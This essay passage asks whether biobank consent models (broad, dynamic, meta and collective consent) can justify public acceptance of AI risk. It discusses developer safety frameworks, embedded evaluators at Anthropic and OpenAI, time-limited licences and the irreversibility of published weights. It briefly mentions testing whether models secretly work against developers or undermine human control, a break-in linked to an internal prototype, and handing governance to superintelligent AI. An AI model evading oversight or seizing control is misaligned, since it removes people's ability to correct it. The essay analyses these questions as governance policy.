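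Severity also matters in research law. *Consent* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on health research, lists circumstances in which researchers may be able to use data or tissue without consent. One is that the risk is low or negligible. Another is that the research serves an overriding public interest and asking for consent is impracticable. An AI company might invoke the second exemption, since it can't ask eight billion people and its model might help cure cancer. But this exemption allows research without consent, so a company that relied on it would need a different argument from broad consent.

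### Purposes, decisions and exits

Developers publish usage policies that ban such things as fraud and help with weapons. These policies do limit how a model can be used, but they treat new uses differently from consent to a stated purpose. If people consent to a purpose such as health research, a new use is outside their consent until someone shows that it belongs inside, whereas a usage policy permits a new use until someone bans it. People keep finding new uses for general-purpose models, so agreeing to a usage policy is close to giving blanket consent with a few exceptions.

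Biobanks don't always have independent oversight either. UK Biobank can fairly be criticized for replacing its outside council with a committee of its own board. But a biobank usually has little to gain from approving any one study, while an AI company may have spent billions of dollars on the model it is deciding whether to release.

Withdrawal from a biobank can also be incomplete. According to *Consent*, international guidelines allow withdrawal to mean only that the biobank collects nothing new, and do not settle whether it must destroy what it already has. An AI subscriber who cancels her account may be in a similar position with her data. But a donor who withdraws stops adding to her risk, while a subscriber who cancels is still exposed to risks from other people's use of the model.

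The case for carrying broad consent over to AI is strongest when it comes to detecting misuse. A developer can run automated monitors over every conversation on its own servers, but a biobank that has sent a sample to a laboratory can't see what the laboratory does with it. The Havasupai learned about the schizophrenia research only after it had taken place.

Monitoring is hard at this scale, though. Suppose people send a model a billion requests a day, and one in a million is for a use outside the agreed scope. A monitor that catches 99% of those and flags 0.1% of the others will flag 990 real cases and about a million permitted ones, so about one flag in a thousand will be correct. Biobanks avoid this problem because researchers have to describe their studies before they get any samples, and developers could require something similar for the most dangerous uses. Neither method works if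 a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, because anyone with suitable computers can then use a copy in private.

The analogy works much better on a smaller scale. A hospital could ask each patient once to agree to AI tools in her own care, have a committee approve each tool, and let her ask for a doctor to do the work instead. The patient would bear most of the risk from those tools, their purpose would be clear and limited, and she could withdraw. But she would be consenting only to the hospital's use of a general-purpose model, not to the developer's decision to release it to everyone else.

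### Rules that developers write for themselves

If broad consent is consent to governance, an incomplete list of uses matters less. A member of the public could agree to AI governance without knowing what people will do with AI, as long as the governance exists and someone can describe it to her.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a safety framework that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and describes the safeguards the company will use when a model reaches one. These frameworks are specific enough to explain to the public. But the company that wrote the framework also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the threshold later.

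Informed people can disagree about such decisions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had consented on the understanding that Anthropic would respect that threshold could not have told whether the company was keeping to those terms.

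Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the science can support them. No settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' tests. This is less of a problem for a biobank's committee, because people have decades of experience with data breaches and blood samples.

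The European Union has added some outside supervision. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. Under the code, each developer sets and justifies its own criteria for which systemic risks are acceptable, then judges whether its model meets them, and must not go ahead if it doesn't. The developer must also send its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.

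This resembles a biobank that lets applicants write the standards for their own applications, as long as they give reasons. One argument for this approach is that developers know their models best and nobody has an agreed standard to impose. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. But a biobank's committee decides before a study begins, while the Commission would usually step in after people had started using the model. Withdrawing a model also can't retrieve copies of its published weights. People in India or Brazil, who face many of the same risks, have no vote in the EU.

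### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, a problem that arose much earlier in development. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it called for evaluators with the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI promised something like this in September 2026.

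Anthropic began giving a team from METR such access in October. Anthropic cannot veto what the six evaluators publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the information to evaluators and lets them share evidence and conclusions. It also thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

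In November METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

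Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the danger METR was studying. But a member of the public who relied on METR's conclusions would be trusting evidence that neither she nor her elected representatives were allowed to see.

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's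 board, but it can't publish results about internal-only models.

If Transluce found that another internal prototype behaved like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, the committee would hear about it, but the public would not unless OpenAI chose to tell them.

Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it had agreed to send six people to OpenAI for four months to study training, testing and internal use. Mowshowitz quotes the agreement's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

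Critics told NPR that the assessors' access falls well short of employee-like access. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

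By early December Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Whoever is right, the two disagreed about the assessment's scope within three weeks of announcing it, so the public could hardly have known what it was relying on.

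Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't a real check because it has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it evaluates, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. Gyges also thinks Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks is misleading. Gyges wrote before METR's November reports, in which the evaluators publicly questioned one of Anthropic's judgements and disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted. Those reports suggest that METR is more willing to criticise the company than Gyges expected. They don't affect the point about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

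The evaluators probably know more about what they are judging than a biobank's committee does, but the published terms give them less power. METR's team works in Anthropic's offices with the company's internal tools, while the committee mostly reads applications. If the committee turns an application down, however, the study can't use the samples, and none of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a release. So while a donor who consents to governance agrees to let a committee decide, someone who consented to the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI would be agreeing to let the company decide, with outsiders watching and reporting part of what they see.

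### A patient who objects to weapons

A woman with a rare disease might be glad that doctors use a general-purpose model to look for treatments. But she is a pacifist and doesn't want armies to use the same model to choose targets. She also doesn't want political campaigns to use it to change people's minds. She would like to give broad consent to the medical uses only.

A biobank could let a donor exclude her sample from military research. If a weapons laboratory applied, staff would withhold her sample and could still supply everyone else's. A general-purpose AI model has no separate part that belongs to one person, so one person's refusal of military use has no effect unless the developer bans that use for everyone, including people who want the army to have the best tools available.

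The developer could instead build a separate medical model. This might work for software that only reads scans. It works less well when the wanted and unwanted uses depend on the same skill. A chatbot that can persuade a frightened patient to take her tablets can probably also persuade a voter to stay at home, and removing that skill would make the model worse at medical work. So developers mostly have to set limits on customers, through contracts, screening and monitoring. It is hard to check whether a customer follows these limits if that customer is an army running the model on its own secure network.

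Developers can also change the limits. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from the dangers its safety framework tracks and said it would address the problem in other ways, including through its usage rules. OpenAI may have had good reasons for both changes, but someone who had consented because of the earlier rules would have a stronger complaint than the Havasupai, because the Havasupai's consent form did not change.

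Her objection to military use is partly moral, like the "non-welfare interests" that De Vries and colleagues found among donors, but it may be weaker than a donor's. A donor whose blood goes to a weapons laboratory has contributed something of her own. The patient may have contributed only a subscription fee, or nothing if only her doctor uses the model, so it is harder to argue that the army's use of it makes her an accomplice. She objects to persuasive uses, by contrast, because someone may try to manipulate her or her fellow voters, and that objection doesn't depend on her having contributed anything.

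The analogy with biobanks is strongest if people are asked to accept a procedure for deciding how AI is used. Someone who opposes military AI might agree that a parliament should decide about it even if the decision goes against her, just as many pacifists pay taxes that fund an army. But she has much less reason to leave the decision to a company that sells the model to the army.

### The "consent gap"

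Most writing on consent and AI concerns data. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that AI has a "consent gap". People can agree to the first use of their data to train a model, but they can't meaningfully agree to everything the model may later produce using that data. Suppose a voice actor lets a company train a model on her recordings to make audiobooks. The model might later imitate her delivering hate speech, endorsing a politician or giving financial advice.

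Pistilli and Trevelin attribute part of the gap to what they call the scope problem. The actor can't foresee everything a model might say in her voice, so they conclude that she can't give informed consent. That doesn't follow, for the same reason that the argument against broad consent didn't. She could knowingly agree if she knew who approves the scripts and what they will reject. Still, the scope problem does apply to risk, since a developer can't list a model's future dangers any better than its future sentences. The problem is worse for third parties, because the actor can refuse to share her recordings, while they have no similar way to refuse the risk.

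Another cause, the temporality problem, is that consent to training is hard to withdraw. Once a model has learned from the actor's recordings, the developer can't easily remove their influence. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning" to make this easier. One method divides the training data into separate parts, so that the developer can remove one person's data without retraining from scratch. This part of the problem concerns only data, since removing a woman's data from a model would not protect her from its misuse. But Pistilli and Trevelin also point out that developers keep modifying models after people have consented. This does apply to risk, because someone who accepted the dangers of this year's model has not accepted those of a more capable successor.

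The "autonomy trap" is the idea that people who freely consent may end up with fewer choices later. For example, a borrower shares her financial history, and a lender's algorithm then uses data like this to classify her as a bad credit risk. The trap mainly concerns data, because it affects people who consented themselves, not third parties who never did. In one version that concerns risk, a very persuasive model could influence what people think about AI, and therefore whether they continue to accept it.

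Pistilli and Trevelin also describe a diffusion of responsibility. One company may collect the recordings, another train the model and a third sell the product, which leaves it unclear who has to respect the limits the actor set. Much the same problem arises with risk. When a hospital's scheduling software harms a patient, the hospital can blame the vendor and the vendor can blame the developer. A biobank donor, by contrast, knows which organisation to complain to.

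It may help to think of consent as a "waiver of normative expectations", an idea from Catherine Flick, who built on work by Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill. People normally expect others not to copy their voices or endanger their savings, and when they consent, they set aside a particular expectation. This works well for risk because the developer has to say which expectation it wants the public to give up. People could sensibly waive the expectation that a chatbot will never give them a wrong answer, but it is much less clear what they would be waiving if they agreed to "the risks of AI".

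### What a defensible broad consent would need

Broad consent to AI would have to name the purposes it covers, and a new use would be excluded until someone showed that it served one of them. Medicine and translation are clear enough purposes, but "benefiting humanity" is too vague because a company could fit almost any use under it. The terms should also explicitly include or exclude uses to which people are likely to have strong moral objections, such as weapons and political persuasion. UK Biobank's trouble over insurers shows what can happen when the terms don't do this.

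The consent would also need a limit on how severe the harms it covers can be. People can reasonably give open-ended permission for repairable harms, such as fraud losses that an insurance fund repays. A developer whose model might cause a catastrophe would have to ask for permission separately. Since nobody can reliably measure the probability of a catastrophe, the limit would probably have to be based on what a model can do, as the companies' thresholds already are. Someone other than the developer should set it.

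The body that applies these terms must be able to say no before a developer uses a dangerous model internally. It should see everything that METR's team sees at Anthropic. The developer should have no power to choose the body's members, narrow their work or dismiss them. If some evidence has to stay secret, a second body, such as a parliamentary committee meeting in private, should be able to check it.

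Developers would have to keep records of who uses their most capable models and for what, and they could not publish the weights of models above the ceiling. One named company should answer for breaches involving each product, whoever supplied the parts. People should be able to refuse any use that affects only them, for example by asking for a human to read their job application. People would also need a way to challenge deployments that create risks nobody can escape alone. If the purposes, the ceiling or the body in charge changed, the old consent would not cover the new arrangement.

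A government could create most of these conditions by law, and some partly exist already. But even if all of them were in place, the consent would cover only the people who gave it. Biobanks avoid this problem because they can leave out anyone who doesn't sign. An AI developer can't exclude people from the risks, so someone would have to consent on behalf of the whole population, and biobank practice doesn't establish who could do that.

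## Consent that can be renewed and withdrawn

A biobank donor who gives broad consent decides once, and that decision may have to last thirty years. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes an alternative in which a website or app keeps the biobank and its donors in touch, so that donors can agree to new uses, refuse them or change earlier choices.

Suppose a woman gives blood for a study of heart disease and sets her preferences on the biobank's website. She might agree to all heart research, ask to hear about any other study before it starts, and turn off messages for a few months when she is ill. Eight years later, another team applies to use her blood to study dementia. The software finds the donors whose preferences already allow the study and notifies those who want to be asked. She reads about the study and says yes or no. The system records her answer and attaches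 it to her data in encrypted form, so any laboratory that receives the data also receives her conditions.

Later she may decide she doesn't want companies to use her sample. She can change that one setting and stay in the biobank, whereas under broad consent she would normally have to leave altogether. Kaye and colleagues think donors may be less likely to withdraw if they can object to one kind of use.

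### Choosing how to be asked

Tiered consent is simpler. When she joins, a donor ticks the kinds of research she accepts, and the biobank doesn't have to contact her again.

Meta-consent lets people choose how they want to be asked. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, describe a menu with four options: consent to each project, broad consent, blanket consent and blanket refusal. People pick one for each type of data or research. A patient could require companies to ask each time they want to use her hospital records, but let public universities use them without asking. She could change these choices at any time and would get regular reminders to review them.

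According to *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data*, the philosopher Neil Manson objects that meta-consent doesn't make future uses any easier to know. Someone who picks blanket consent from a menu knows no more about later research than someone who signs a blanket form. Ploug and Holm reply that general information is enough for many people, and that anyone who wants more can choose to be asked each time. But this reply relies on the same premise as the defence of broad consent. Offering broad consent on a menu doesn't make it valid if it wasn't already, and if it was, people can consent without the menu, though many may still prefer to have one.

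### A working biobank in South Tyrol

The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study has used dynamic consent since it began in a rural valley in northern Italy in 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) explains that Italian law required specific consent, and new consent for new studies, but that contacting everyone again each time would have cost too much.

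*The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study* describes a consent process that starts with a brochure, which people get at home after booking an appointment. At the study centre they watch a nine-minute film, can question the staff, and then answer questions on a screen. To take part, they must say yes to some of these, such as whether CHRIS may store their samples. They can choose freely on others, including who else may receive their data, which results they want to hear about, and what should happen to their samples if they die or lose mental capacity. They can change these answers online or by telephone.

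Participants therefore don't vote on every study. They give broad consent to research in areas such as heart disease and cancer, and they control a handful of settings. An internal committee and three outside bodies, one of which includes participants, oversee CHRIS, as *Legal issues in governing genetic biobanks* describes.

The CHRIS study aimed to recruit at least 10,000 people and recruited 13,393. Of these, 99.7% agreed to let research partners use their data, and 86% agreed that research could continue if they died or lost capacity. Between 2011 and 2018, only 22 people changed any of their choices, about one in 600. Half of the changes came within 18 days, though one came after more than five and a half years.

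People may have made so few changes because they were content, or because they had forgotten the settings existed. Mascalzoni and colleagues, who expect more changes as CHRIS shares more data, found in a 2014 survey that participants valued being able to change their minds. People can reasonably value an option they never use, but 22 changes are weak evidence of whether the other 13,371 people would still agree if asked.

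### Who answers, and what silence means

A larger Australian project shows how much depends on how people are asked. It offered couples a test for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. Participants could also answer ten optional questions about later research with their samples and data. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23.5% of 18,212 people answered them. The rest remained under the broad consent they had given on a different page.

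This may not reflect strong support for broad consent, because 91% of the people who used the main website and didn't answer had never opened the page with the questions. Of the 86 people who enrolled through a form that took them to the questions automatically, 87% answered. All 132 people who enrolled with staff beside them answered. The questions were optional for everyone.

Of those who answered, 78% would let universities use their samples and data, but only 34% would let companies do so. The people who stayed on broad consent might have been more permissive. However, in the group of 132 people who all answered, 69% of answers were yes, only slightly more than the 66% among respondents as a whole. Though the group is small, its answers suggest that many people on broad consent would also have refused something.

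Of the 4,081 people who answered on the website, 272 changed an answer, and most changes came within an hour of the first answers. Later changes were more common just after couples received their test results and after an email warned everyone that the website would close. News of a large data breach at a telecommunications company seemed to have no effect. People apparently reconsider their consent when something connected with the study prompts them, so a biobank that never prompts them will see few changes.

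Response rates were low in other projects too. *Evaluation of CTRL*, a study of an earlier version of the Australian software, found that 15% of eligible patients registered. Ploug and Holm invited 1,000 Danes to try a meta-consent app, and 221 completed it. Of these, 62% wanted a request each time a company planned to use their data for research, compared with 30% for public research. Only 4% refused company research outright, and 1% refused public research.

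Suppose a biobank writes to all its donors about a new use of their samples, 60% reply, and 90% of those agree. The biobank could truthfully announce that 90% of respondents approved, but only 54% of donors have consented (0.6 × 0.9). Another 6% have refused, and 40% have said nothing. Treating silence as agreement would raise the total to 94%, but it would be fair only if the silent donors knew about the question, had time to answer and understood how the biobank would treat silence.

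Requiring people to actively renew their consent creates the opposite problem. If 95% of the remaining donors renewed each year, about 60% of the original group would be left after ten years (0.95^10). Many of the rest would have dropped out because they moved house or missed an email, without objecting to the research.

### Fatigue, routine and exclusion

Ploug and Holm call it routinisation when frequent requests lead people to agree or refuse out of habit. Sheehan and colleagues point out that a biobank can either send donors each new choice or leave them to look for it. Donors may get tired of the choices they are sent, while those left to look need enough time to find out about a study before it starts. Either way, many may end up giving something like broad or blanket consent by default.

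Kaye and colleagues answer that donors don't have to receive constant requests, because they can choose broad consent and turn off the messages. This is a good answer for donors who make that choice knowingly, but the Australian results suggest that many people don't make it at all.

Giving people more control also takes more of their time. Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, showed two consent screens to seven heart patients aged 55 to 74. Most preferred the longer, more detailed version, but they also wanted the process to take little effort. They were happy with shortcuts for sharing data with doctors and researchers and wanted finer control over sharing with insurers and public authorities. This is weak evidence, since there were only seven patients and all were used to tracking their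 own health, but it suggests that a biobank could sensibly limit requests by asking donors mainly about the recipients and uses they distrust.

Online consent also excludes people. Of the 1,000 Danes Ploug and Holm invited, 188 could not take part because they had no suitable phone or tablet. In CHRIS, older participants found the website harder to use, so staff offer help in person, on paper and by telephone. These measures cost money, but providing them is much easier than solving fatigue.

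### Where authority belongs

Sheehan and colleagues have a more basic objection, which they call the authority problem. They argue that dynamic consent gives donors authority over how they participate without any justification for why they should have it. Customers in a sandwich shop choose their own fillings because they are the authorities on their lunch. But research exists to help future patients, and designing it takes expertise that most donors lack.

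Supporters can reply that researchers already decide which choices to offer donors. Kaye and colleagues let the biobank set the options, and the CHRIS team decided which questions participants must agree to and which they may answer freely. But Sheehan and colleagues also think it is acceptable for a biobank to offer no choices beyond joining and leaving. Their argument from expertise is less convincing here, because researchers know better than a donor whether a choice would ruin a study, but they have no special knowledge of whether she should mind a company profiting from her blood.

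Bruns and Winkler (2024), in another paper called *Dynamic consent*, doubt that more choices make people more autonomous. They imagine a donor who allows one study and refuses another on a whim, by pressing the wrong button, or because a woman leads the second study. They see no duty to act on such choices. A mistaken click is not a real refusal, but their reasoning about the other examples would also let a doctor ignore a competent patient's refusal of surgery if the patient had a silly reason or disliked female surgeons. Doctors have to respect such refusals.

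Their other argument matters more for AI. Some donors want medical research as a whole to change, for example by paying more attention to women's health. Bruns and Winkler point out that consent can't achieve this, because it gives each person authority only over her own affairs. Most objections to powerful AI are also about what everyone does, so letting each person choose her own settings wouldn't answer them.

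### An AI system that explains the consent

In *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024) propose a way to keep donors informed without constantly sending them requests. A donor gives broad consent, to which she can add conditions. The biobank creates a unique digital token for her sample on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The token stores her conditions and a log of how researchers use the sample. Software checks each laboratory's request against the conditions, and a chatbot with access to the study documents explains the log to her in as much detail as she likes. She can then narrow or withdraw her consent.

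Julian Savulescu co-wrote both the proposal and the paper by Sheehan and colleagues. The two positions are compatible because broad consent remains the default. The log could have helped the Havasupai by letting them see a planned schizophrenia study before it began, if someone had checked the log.

Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* that the chatbot may get facts wrong even when it has the right documents, and that a permanent record is difficult to reconcile with people's right under European law to have their data erased. The record would probably be private, and donors would see it only through the chatbot, so they ask why an ordinary database wouldn't do. They suggest letting donors inspect the record directly and opt out of the chatbot. They add that communities with reason to distrust medical research may not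 trust AI either.

In the same journal, Bartlett, Bowden and colleagues (2025) object that the chatbot would explain the consent differently to each donor. Even if the biobank knows exactly what the consent covers, two donors who read different analogies may think they have agreed to different things. An AI company that used this method to explain the risks of its own model would also have a conflict of interest.

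Alexiou and colleagues ask what happens to a donor who never uses the chatbot. Barnes and colleagues say that using it is optional, so she apparently stays on broad consent. The system may give her better records and enforcement, but her consent is no better informed.

### A licence that expires

Individual dynamic consent can't protect anyone from other people's use of a model, but a public body could apply the same practice of revisiting decisions. It could authorise a model for a limited period, watch what happens and then decide again. Whether any public body has the standing to do this for everyone is a separate question.

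The authorisation would state which uses it covers, who may have access and in what form. It would expire on a fixed date, and events such as a failed safety test, a major upgrade or losses above a set amount would trigger an earlier review. The body would also need the power to stop a use while the facts were still in dispute, since otherwise a developer could continue throughout a long inquiry. If the body had not decided on renewal by the expiry date, the authorisation would end, so silence would count as refusal, unlike in a biobank that keeps using samples until donors object.

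Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January. The body first allows three months of internal testing on isolated computers, because a model can harm outsiders before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. In April, after outside evaluators report, it lets 5,000 vetted users in hospitals, banks and universities try the model. In July it authorises general release for a year, only through the developer's own servers. The permission covers writing, programming, translation and medical information, but excludes imitating real people's voices and publishing the model's weights.

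In October the developer wants to let the model spend money from users' bank accounts. This is a new use, so the developer has to apply, and the body approves it with a limit on each payment. In December, banks trace a series of frauds to criminals who have got round the block on imitating voices. The losses are large enough to trigger a review. The body suspends all audio features the same day, leaves the text service running and gives the developer six weeks to fix the problem. Before the permission expires the following July, the body reviews the year's harms and what people have since discovered the model can do. It also considers the combined risk from all the models it has authorised, because many small risks can add up to one that nobody would have accepted.

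Officials can get consent fatigue too. A body that renewed dozens of permissions a year might start signing them without reading the evidence, especially if hospitals and businesses had come to depend on the models. The body might also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If permissions expired by default, much of the burden of delay would fall on the developer, giving it a reason to provide evidence early. But patients who could benefit from the model would also have to wait, so the body would need firm deadlines and enough staff to meet them.

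### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, while keeping its current models available. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) and that he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

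The announcement shows that a leading developer can separate training from release and make release depend on safety work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the announcement didn't frighten investors. A developer that called staged release impractical would now have to explain why Anthropic could do it.

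The "we" in Amodei's sentence is Anthropic, though. The company decided to pause, set the conditions for resuming and will judge whether it has met them. No public body required the pause, and the company can end it without asking anyone. The pause may well have made people safer, but it isn't public authorisation, just as a researcher who postpones a study hasn't obtained her participants' consent.

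### What withdrawal can achieve

A public body's power to stop a model depends on how people get access to it. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse new requests within minutes. It can also remove one feature or block one group of users. These steps won't recover money criminals have already stolen or erase instructions people have saved. The developer also still has the model, so an order to stop the model would need to cover internal use if that was part of the danger.

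Switching off a model that other companies have built into their services is harder. If a hospital's scheduling software runs on a model its vendor rents, the software might fail overnight. That could harm patients, so officials would hesitate to order a sudden withdrawal. To keep the power usable, the body could require important services to have a substitute ready, such as another model or staff who can do the work by hand. It could also bar new customers from using the model at once and, if the danger allowed, give existing ones a month to switch.

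Withdrawing consent achieves least after a developer has published a model's weights. A government can order large websites to remove them, and law-abiding businesses will stop using them, which may reduce casual misuse. But anyone who has a copy can keep running, altering and sharing it. Kaye and colleagues' system can keep a donor's conditions attached to her encrypted data, whereas a licence for downloadable weights relies on people choosing to obey it.

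Permission to publish weights is therefore effectively permanent, even if it carries an expiry date. The body should make that decision separately, after a period of hosted use, and base it on what people who ignore every rule might do with the model. Publishing weights also lets independent researchers study them and small companies use the model without depending on a large one. In some cases these benefits may justify an irreversible decision, but the body can't treat the possibility of later withdrawal as a reason to publish.

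### Consenting to what nobody can undo

People can validly consent to irreversible things. A woman who gives her brother a kidney can't have it back, and nobody thinks this makes her consent worthless. She should think harder than she would about giving blood, and her doctors should make sure she understands the decision is final.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that if a man sells himself into slavery, the contract should have no force. Mill usually thinks that others should leave an adult free to make choices that affect mainly himself, even bad ones. But he writes that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". The reason for respecting the man's choices is his liberty, and with this choice he gives up all later use of it.

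The kidney donor gives up an organ but can still make decisions about the rest of her life. Publishing a model's weights is usually more like her donation than like the slave's contract. The public can't recover the copies, but it can still pass laws, improve its defences and refuse the next model. The comparison is less reassuring if the weights could help someone cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to make decisions. Even then, Mill's argument doesn't settle the matter, because his slave is certain to lose his freedom, while the public would face only a chance of extinction. People accept small chances of death for good reasons, but it still matters how large the chance is and whether the people who bear it agreed to it.

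Permanently handing over political power to AI would be much closer to slavery. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman both spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. According to Castro, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. Amodei also distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

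The views of some employees don't establish the company's policy, and the people in this dispute may disagree less than the headlines suggest. But suppose a majority did vote to let a superintelligent system govern permanently. Mill's argument would apply even if the system ruled more wisely than any parliament, as its supporters might argue it would, because the argument doesn't depend on the master being cruel. Constitutions also limit what later voters can do, as supporters might point out, but most allow amendments, and people have overthrown the ones that didn't. People might be unable to amend or overthrow the rule of a system much more capable than they are.

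Some philosophers think Mill was wrong to rule out selling oneself into slavery, because an adult who may ruin his life in other ways should be allowed to ruin it in this one. Even if they are right, their argument doesn't justify the majority's choice in this example. Mill's slave sells only himself, whereas the voters would also be giving away the freedom of everyone who voted no and of people not yet born.

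Amodei usefully distinguishes governing from completing a task, but people could lose control one task at a time. A passenger who dislikes a self-driving car can take a bus the next day. If AI ran a country's electricity grid for twenty years and the last engineers who could run it without AI retired, the country could no longer take the task back, even though nobody had voted to give it up. A public body could guard against this by renewing the AI's permission only if staff had run the grid without it for a day, just as hospitals test their backup generators.

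## Consent given by a public as a whole

A public body that licenses a model decides for everyone, including people who would have refused. If most of the public supported the licence, one could say that the public as a whole had consented. But the people who opposed it did not consent, and they face the same risks as everyone else.

Suppose a town votes 600 to 400 to let a company store dangerous chemicals beside the river. Hansson would not call this informed consent, because none of the 400 can veto the plan. Some philosophers who defend collective consent reply that a veto suits some group decisions, and that in the others each person's power should depend on what she has at stake. A family living next to the tanks would then have more say than a family on the far side of town.

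For many of the harms from AI, giving more voting power to people with more at stake would be fairer than giving everyone an equal vote. An illustrator who might lose her living would have more say than someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays. Somebody would have to measure the stakes, though, and a dying man who hopes a model will find a cure also has a great deal at stake. The proposal makes little difference to the risk of extinction, because nearly everyone would lose the same thing. The family next to the tanks could also still lose the vote, and they wouldn't have agreed to the decision even though the extra voting power made it fairer to them.

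### Groups that can refuse

Medical researchers have long dealt with consent by groups. According to *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries*, consent in many developing countries may be invalid if the family or community has no part in it. In malaria trials in Mali, researchers treated the community's consent as the first stage of a longer process. Such a process works only if every group the researchers consult can veto the study. The community's consent also can't replace the individual's, so a villager can refuse to take part in a trial that the elders have approved.

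This kind of group consent adds to the protection that individual consent gives people. It can cover interests that a whole community shares, such as the Havasupai's interest in what researchers studied with their blood. But a developer that can't get individual consent can't use group consent as a substitute, because each member of the group must still be able to refuse.

Indigenous peoples have a different claim, that governments should get their "free, prior and informed consent" before approving projects on their land. *Consultation, Consent, and the Silencing of Indigenous Communities* describes how several states accept this right but deny that it includes a veto. Colombia, for example, said so in a footnote to the American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. If a community refuses a mine and the government lets the company dig anyway, the government has consulted the community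 without getting its consent.

Now suppose the community does have a veto and votes by a majority to accept the mine. The vote works like consent from the community to the company, since the company may now do something that would otherwise have wronged the community. A member who voted against the mine still hasn't consented. If the decision binds her, that is because the community has the authority to decide for its members. Similarly, when a company's board votes to sign a lease, the company has agreed to pay the rent, but a director who voted against the lease has not.

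A public could therefore consent to AI in one important sense, by giving a developer permission that it was free to withhold. That permission would answer the complaint that nobody asked the public, but someone who voted no would still need other reasons to accept the result. For example, her vote counted equally, the majority can't take away her basic rights, and she can try to reverse the decision later.

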